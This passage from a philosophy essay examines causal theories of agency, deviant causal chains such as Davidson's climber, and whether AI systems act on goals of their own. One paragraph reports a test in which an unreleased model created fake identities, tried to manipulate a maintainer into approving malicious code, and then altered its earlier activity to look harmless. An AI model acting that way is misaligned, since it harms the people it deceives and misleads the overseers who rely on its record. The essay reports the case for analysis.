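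Davidson's opponents argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, but the description of a want to turn on a light includes turning on a light. He answered that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the two events are still causally connected. His opponents also objected that no law connects threats, for example, with what threatened people do. Davidson replied that someone who sees a rock break a window can be certain of the cause without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Similarly, an experimenter who moves the cheese and sees the mouse turn round can be certain of the cause without knowing a law that predicts the mouse's movements.

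### The climber who loses his nerve

A belief and a desire can also cause the movement they make sense of without the person acting for that reason. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his hands loosen. He has a reason to let go, and it causes him to let go, but he doesn't do it intentionally.

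Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Some chains deviate outside the body, as in Daniel Bennett's story of a man who shoots at his enemy and misses, but starts a stampede of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. David Armstrong suggested that the result must come about roughly as the agent had reasoned it would. This condition rules out Bennett's case but not the climber's, where the chain deviates before he has done anything. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he came to see the theory as giving only necessary conditions for agency, and that most later defenders have kept looking for the missing condition.

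Requiring that a system would adapt if the consequences changed does not supply what is missing, because the climber passes that test. If he knew that the rope was tied to his harness, so that he would carry the weight whatever he did with his hands, the dreadful thought would never occur to him and his grip would stay firm. His grip therefore depends on what loosening it would bring about, much as the mouse's direction depends on where the cheese is. He would also pass Kenton and colleagues' cutting tests, because he stops responding once his grip makes no difference.

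A stranger piece of equipment does separate him from a climber who lets go on purpose. Suppose the rope runs through a clamp that drops the man only if somebody squeezes it harder:

| What would get rid of the weight | A climber who wants to drop the man and acts on it | A climber who loses his nerve |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening his grip | Loosens it | Loosens it |
| Nothing he can do with his hands | Holds on | Holds on |
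| Tightening his grip | Tightens it | Loosens it |

Fear would loosen the nervous climber's grip whether or not that served the climber's goal. To rule out this case, a test must require an agent to adapt in ways that serve its goal, across changes varied enough to expose a response that served the goal only by luck. Kenton and colleagues' theorem meets this requirement because it assumes that agents always choose the best policy. But their algorithms check only whether a policy responds to changes, so they would label the climber's grip a decision.

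Another complication is that the climber may be a perfectly good agent on every other day. The tests show how someone generally acts, but whether he let go for a reason depends on whether he would have squeezed harder at that moment if that had been the way to drop the man. We can't return a person to an earlier state to check this. Engineers can often restore a program to its state just before it acted and change one thing about its situation, so deviant causes may be easier to rule out in software than in people.

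### Adaptation that comes from other people

A hypothetical delivery robot follows a route stored in a file. When a bridge closes, its engineers read the news and edit the file, and the next morning the robot takes the ferry. When the bridge reopens, they edit the file again, and the robot goes back to using the bridge. To someone on the street who doesn't know about the edits, the robot seems to adapt sensibly.

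There is a good reason for the new route, but it is the engineers' reason and not the robot's. The engineers wanted the parcels to arrive and believed that the ferry would get them there, and this belief and desire caused the robot's journey as they had planned. An experimenter could show that the reason is theirs by keeping news of the closure from them and watching the robot drive up to the barrier. In a mechanised causal graph, adding a variable for the engineers' edit moves the label "decision" from the robot's route to the edit, just as adding the blueprint moved it away from the thermometer. If the engineers instead write a program that reads traffic reports and edits the file, no person responds to the closure, and the robot and the program together would pass the test.

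A language model's adaptation could come from other people in a less obvious way. The model has learned from many accounts of people who heard that a bridge was closed and took the ferry. When a user mentions a closed bridge, the model may suggest the ferry because such accounts usually continue that way, not because the ferry would get the user across.

These explanations predict different behaviour in situations where people often adapt badly. People who have paid for theatre tickets often sit through a dreadful play, though leaving would cost them nothing more. A system that only copied human reactions would recommend staying about as often as people stay, while one that aimed at a pleasant evening would recommend leaving. Unfamiliar changes, such as a ferry that takes only left-handed passengers on Tuesdays, also help to distinguish the explanations. If a system adapted well to hundreds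 of these, it couldn't be relying on a stock of recorded reactions, and it would hardly matter that it had learned by copying. Children learn to look before crossing the road by copying their parents, but they may come to do it to avoid being run over.

Critics of language models have called them "stochastic parrots", meaning that their output merely fits the statistics of their training text. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann. Accurate beliefs about the world might be very useful for predicting text, so training a system to predict text could give it beliefs as a by-product. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question. (Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have beliefs and desires, a condition that rules out a thermostat much more clearly than it does a language model.)

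Even a system that adapts well on its own may have a different goal from the one it seems to have. An actor who plays a burglar walks to the safe wherever the stagehands have put it, but he isn't after the money. Similarly, a model that writes in the voice of a character may adapt what it writes to the character's goal without having that goal itself. To test whether the model has the goal, an experimenter would have to change what helps the character without changing what makes a good performance.

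### Where is the agent?

Some philosophers think that the standard theory leaves something out even when the causal chain isn't deviant. Suppose a smoker hates his craving but lights a cigarette anyway. The craving and his belief about cigarettes cause him to light up in the ordinary way, but he may feel that the craving produced the action without him. David Velleman argued in 1992 that since people can disown the attitudes that move them, those attitudes don't "add up to the agent's being involved". In his view, the theory describes defective actions at best. He proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the agent's part, since nobody could disown that desire.

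Michael Bratman gives that role to policies about one's own motives, such as a policy of ignoring cravings when deciding what to do. These policies help to unify a person over time, and Bratman thinks they therefore represent where the agent stands. Alfred Mele considers the search for something to fill the role misguided. He argues that a desire can't be the agent, because desires don't deliberate or decide, and that the smoker does take part in his action, if only half-heartedly. Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, rejects the standard theory altogether. She thinks we should stop looking for an agent among the workings of the mind and start from a person's place in the world.

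The formal accounts face the same objection, because a mechanised causal graph contains no variable for Mr Jones himself. Algorithm 2 sorts decisions and utilities into groups and calls each group an agent. Suppose the smoker locks his cigarettes in a box every morning for his health and breaks it open every evening for the nicotine. If his morning decision responds only to health and his evening decision only to nicotine, no chain of terminal arrows connects them, so the algorithm identifies two agents, and the graph does not show which of them represents him.

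Mele's reply works well for the formal accounts, because they are meant to identify goal-directed behaviour in general, including half-hearted cases, rather than to describe its highest form. Bratman's idea could also be added to a graph fairly easily. A policy about one's own motives affects one's later decisions, so an experimenter could look for it as for any other cause.

Agent-causal theories, which Roderick Chisholm and others have defended, give the more radical answer that a person causes an action, and that this isn't just a matter of events inside the person causing it. C. D. Broad objected in 1952 that such theories don't explain why an action happens when it does. Mr Jones exists all day, so his existence can't explain why he turns on the tap at noon.

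Davidson posed a dilemma for these theories. Mr Jones's causing his hand to move is either a separate event from his moving it or the same event. If it is separate and is also something he did, then moving his hand wasn't the first thing he did. If it is separate but isn't something he did, the theory explains an action by a causing that nobody does, which is even more obscure than the action. If it is the same event, "he caused the movement" adds nothing to "he moved his hand".

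*Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025) draws eight criteria from thermodynamics and systems biology. It argues that if a system meets all eight, the system as a whole causes its actions, in a way that fits with natural science. The causal accounts don't seem to rule this out. Telling Mr Jones about his new grass is an intervention on the whole man, and causal abstraction already allows a modeller to treat a complicated system as a single variable.

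### Is a useful explanation good evidence?

List applies the philosophers' debate to AI. He thinks an AI system has free will, in an everyday sense that doesn't involve breaking the laws of nature, if it acts on goals and beliefs, it has more than one course of action open to it, and its goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does.

To check whether a system meets them, List starts from Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett counts anything that the stance reliably predicts as an intentional system, whereas List takes the stance's success as evidence that the system really has goals, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence for gravity. He adds that we shouldn't ascribe this kind of agency unless doing so explains the system clearly better than leaving it out. A thermostat doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a chess computer that scores every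 legal move and plays the best one, because a fixed rule explains each of them just as well.

People may find it hard to apply the threshold fairly because they readily see goals and feelings. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by putting the user's words into ready-made questions. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) recounts that Weizenbaum was astonished when people credited it with empathy. An experiment would have corrected them by showing that ELIZA would ask the same questions whether or not those questions helped anybody.

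List also allows that ascribing agency to a system is warranted if the system is too complex for any other kind of explanation to be practical. That makes the verdict depend partly on the state of research. If engineers learned to explain a network by its circuits, the case for its agency would weaken, even though the network hadn't changed. List could answer that goals would often still give the better explanation, as they do for people. But the causal tests avoid the problem, because whether a system changes course when its actions stop working doesn't depend on what anyone knows about its circuits.

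List argues that a computer program can meet his second condition even though its rules and exact state allow only one next step, because what is possible depends on the level of description. If we describe a robot only as wanting to deliver a parcel and having two routes, it could take either. A complete description of its circuits might leave only one route possible, but we don't use that description when we explain the robot's actions in terms of goals.

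### Goals and circuits

List's third condition faces an old objection. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, Jennie eats a peach because she wants one. But nerve signals make her muscles contract, and that is enough to move her arm, so her desire seems to play no part in causing the movement. The same objection applies to a robot, whose circuits are enough to turn its wheels.

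In 2009, List and Menzies answered this in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* by defining a cause as something that makes a difference. List later wrote that a mental state causes an action if the person would not have acted that way without the state, and would have acted that way with it in other similar circumstances.

For example, a small robot might store its destination in three memory cells, each holding 0 or 1. It goes to the station if at least two cells hold 1, and to the hospital otherwise. The cells now hold 1, 1, 1, so the robot is heading for the station. The smallest change to this pattern would flip one cell, to something such as 1, 1, 0, and the robot would still go to the station. So the exact pattern doesn't make the difference. But if the robot's destination weren't the station, it would go to the hospital, and whenever its destination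 is the station, it goes there. By this definition, the destination causes the journey, even though a destination is always just some pattern in the cells.

The result depends on how the robot works. If the robot had only one cell, the cell's state and the destination would make exactly the same difference. If the pattern 1, 1, 0 sent the robot to the station by another road, the exact pattern would make a difference to which road it took. List and Menzies therefore treat it as a contingent matter whether the physical details exclude a higher-level cause. For this robot, an engineer could settle the question in a few minutes by flipping cells.

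In *Mental causation and exclusion*, Bermúdez and Cahen object to Menzies's version of the theory. In that version, exclusion can also run downwards, so a higher-level cause can rule out the physical state that realises it as a cause. The destination would then have caused the robot's journey, and the pattern 1, 1, 1 would not have. But physicalists believe that physical events have physical causes, so they would still need a physical cause for the turning of the wheels. Bermúdez and Cahen conclude that Menzies must choose between three unsatisfactory options.

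The objection is serious for a physicalist who wants a single notion of cause, but less serious if there are two. Jaegwon Kim, a leading proponent of the exclusion problem, thought of a cause as something that produces its effect, the way a current drives a motor. The causal accounts of agency need a cause only to make a difference to its effect, because their experiments test how changing one thing would change another.

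Difference-making doesn't rule out deviant causes, though. Without his wish to be rid of the weight, the climber would have held on, and in similar circumstances the same wish would probably unnerve him again. His wish made the difference to whether he held on, so List's third condition has to be strengthened in the same way as the causal test.

### Goals that somebody else supplied

Rehak denies that any existing AI system is an agent. For Rehak, agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. AI systems get their goals from outside, and manufacturers and operators adjust the systems if they don't fulfil their purpose, as people do with tools. Rehak also warns that calling these systems agents distracts from the companies and authorities that build and use them.

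The claim about internal representations is hard to maintain, given a 2023 study cited by List in which Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models encode where places are and when events happened. The point about adjustments is right about the delivery robot, whose engineers did all the adapting, but it is less convincing for systems that also adapt between adjustments.

A goal can come from outside a system and still be the system's own. Otherwise, people would have very few goals of their own, since nobody chooses to get hungry, and a courier delivers parcels to addresses that other people picked.

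The courier still differs from a navigation app because she has a goal of her own that explains why she took on the one her employer gave her. She delivers parcels for the wages, and would stop if the wages stopped. The app has no further goal that explains why it plans a route to the destination a driver types in. Language models seem to fall somewhere in between. A model that carries out most instructions but refuses some must be responding to something besides the instruction, and experimenters can vary the instructions to find out what it is.

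Sometimes nobody supplied the goal, as when the first CoinRun program learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a more worrying case, which the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026. During a cyber-security test, an unreleased Anthropic model researched the maintainers of some software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate one of them into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The model was given its overall goal, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Rehak would attribute such behaviour to design decisions, randomness or error, which may well explain how it arose but not what the fake identities were for.

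Rehak's worry about responsibility is a good one, but it doesn't require denying that AI systems are agents. Owners can be liable for what their dogs do even though dogs have goals.

Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, have a stricter idea of what makes a goal one's own. A bacterium that stops feeding ceases to exist, so it has a standard of success that no observer gave it. A language model, by contrast, continues to exist when it answers badly. On these grounds, Barandiaran and Almendros concluded in 2025 that current language models are not agents. This criterion clearly separates organisms from programs, but it is a poor guide to who acts for reasons, because someone who gives her life for a cause acts for a reason that has nothing to do with keeping herself alive.

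The philosopher Patrick Butlin requires agents to learn from the outcomes of their own actions, which machines can do. A program that learned to drive by driving would qualify, while one that learned only from recordings of drivers would not, even if the two drove equally well. Similarly, a language model learns what happened when other people acted by predicting text, and learns from the results of its own outputs through reinforcement learning. Applied strictly, the requirement would exclude a program made by copying the first driving program's parameters onto a new computer, because the copy has never driven, even though it behaves identically. It would be strange to call only the original an agent, so the copy presumably has to inherit the original's history.

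Leonard Dung prefers to assess agency on several graded dimensions rather than by a single requirement. Fourie lists the dimensions as goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system can rank high on one and low on another. A chess program plans many moves ahead but affects only the board, and a thermostat heats a whole building without planning. The causal tests bear mainly on goal-directedness, so a system could pass them and still rank low on the other dimensions.

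### Consciousness, responsibility and kinds of agency

The causal accounts don't require two items on Rehak's list, conscious decision and responsibility, because they depend only on how a system adapts. Davidson didn't require conscious reasoning either. For him, someone can add a spice to a stew to improve the taste without having thought it through, as long as they would have reasoned that way if they had been aware of their attitudes at the time.

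List argues that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of agency he describes. We can imagine a being that pursues goals but experiences nothing, and another that has experiences but controls nothing. Some philosophers hold instead that only conscious beings can have goals. If they are right, some of the systems that pass the tests may only behave as if they had goals, and we could not discover this by experimenting on the effects of their actions.

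List holds that moral responsibility requires the capacity to think in moral terms as well as agency. Great apes plausibly choose and control what they do, but they largely lack that capacity. The mouse on the ice changes direction to get the cheese, but nobody would hold it morally responsible for taking it.

Fourie thinks that researchers have paid too much attention to whether AI systems are agents, and to what extent, and proposes asking which kind of agency they have. The proposal sorts agency by whether it is moral or legal, whether one individual or a collective has it, and whether the agent is human. This gives eight combinations, which Fourie classifies by how widely scholars accept them:

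| Who acts | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| A human being | Conventional | Conventional |
| A group of people | Contested | Contested |
| A non-human collective, such as a company | Contested | Conventional |
| A non-human individual, such as an animal or an AI system | Controversial | Controversial |

Legal agency is the capacity to create rights and duties by one's own actions, not just to have them. A newborn, for example, can inherit a house but can't sell it. Fourie doubts that any AI system meets the conditions for moral agency, but thinks the law might one day recognise some as legal agents. That status would supplement the responsibility of developers and owners rather than replace it.

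The classification helps keep legal questions apart from moral ones, but it can't replace the question that the causal accounts address. It includes the mouse only as a candidate for legal or moral standing, and the mouse goes after the cheese regardless of its standing.

Fourie leaves open what it would mean to penalise an AI system that the law treated as an agent, and the causal tests would help somewhat with this question. A fine works on a company because the company changes its conduct when that conduct costs it money. A fine would work on an AI system only if the system could find out about the penalty and would act differently because of it. If only the makers adapted, as the delivery robot's engineers did, a court might as well fine them instead.
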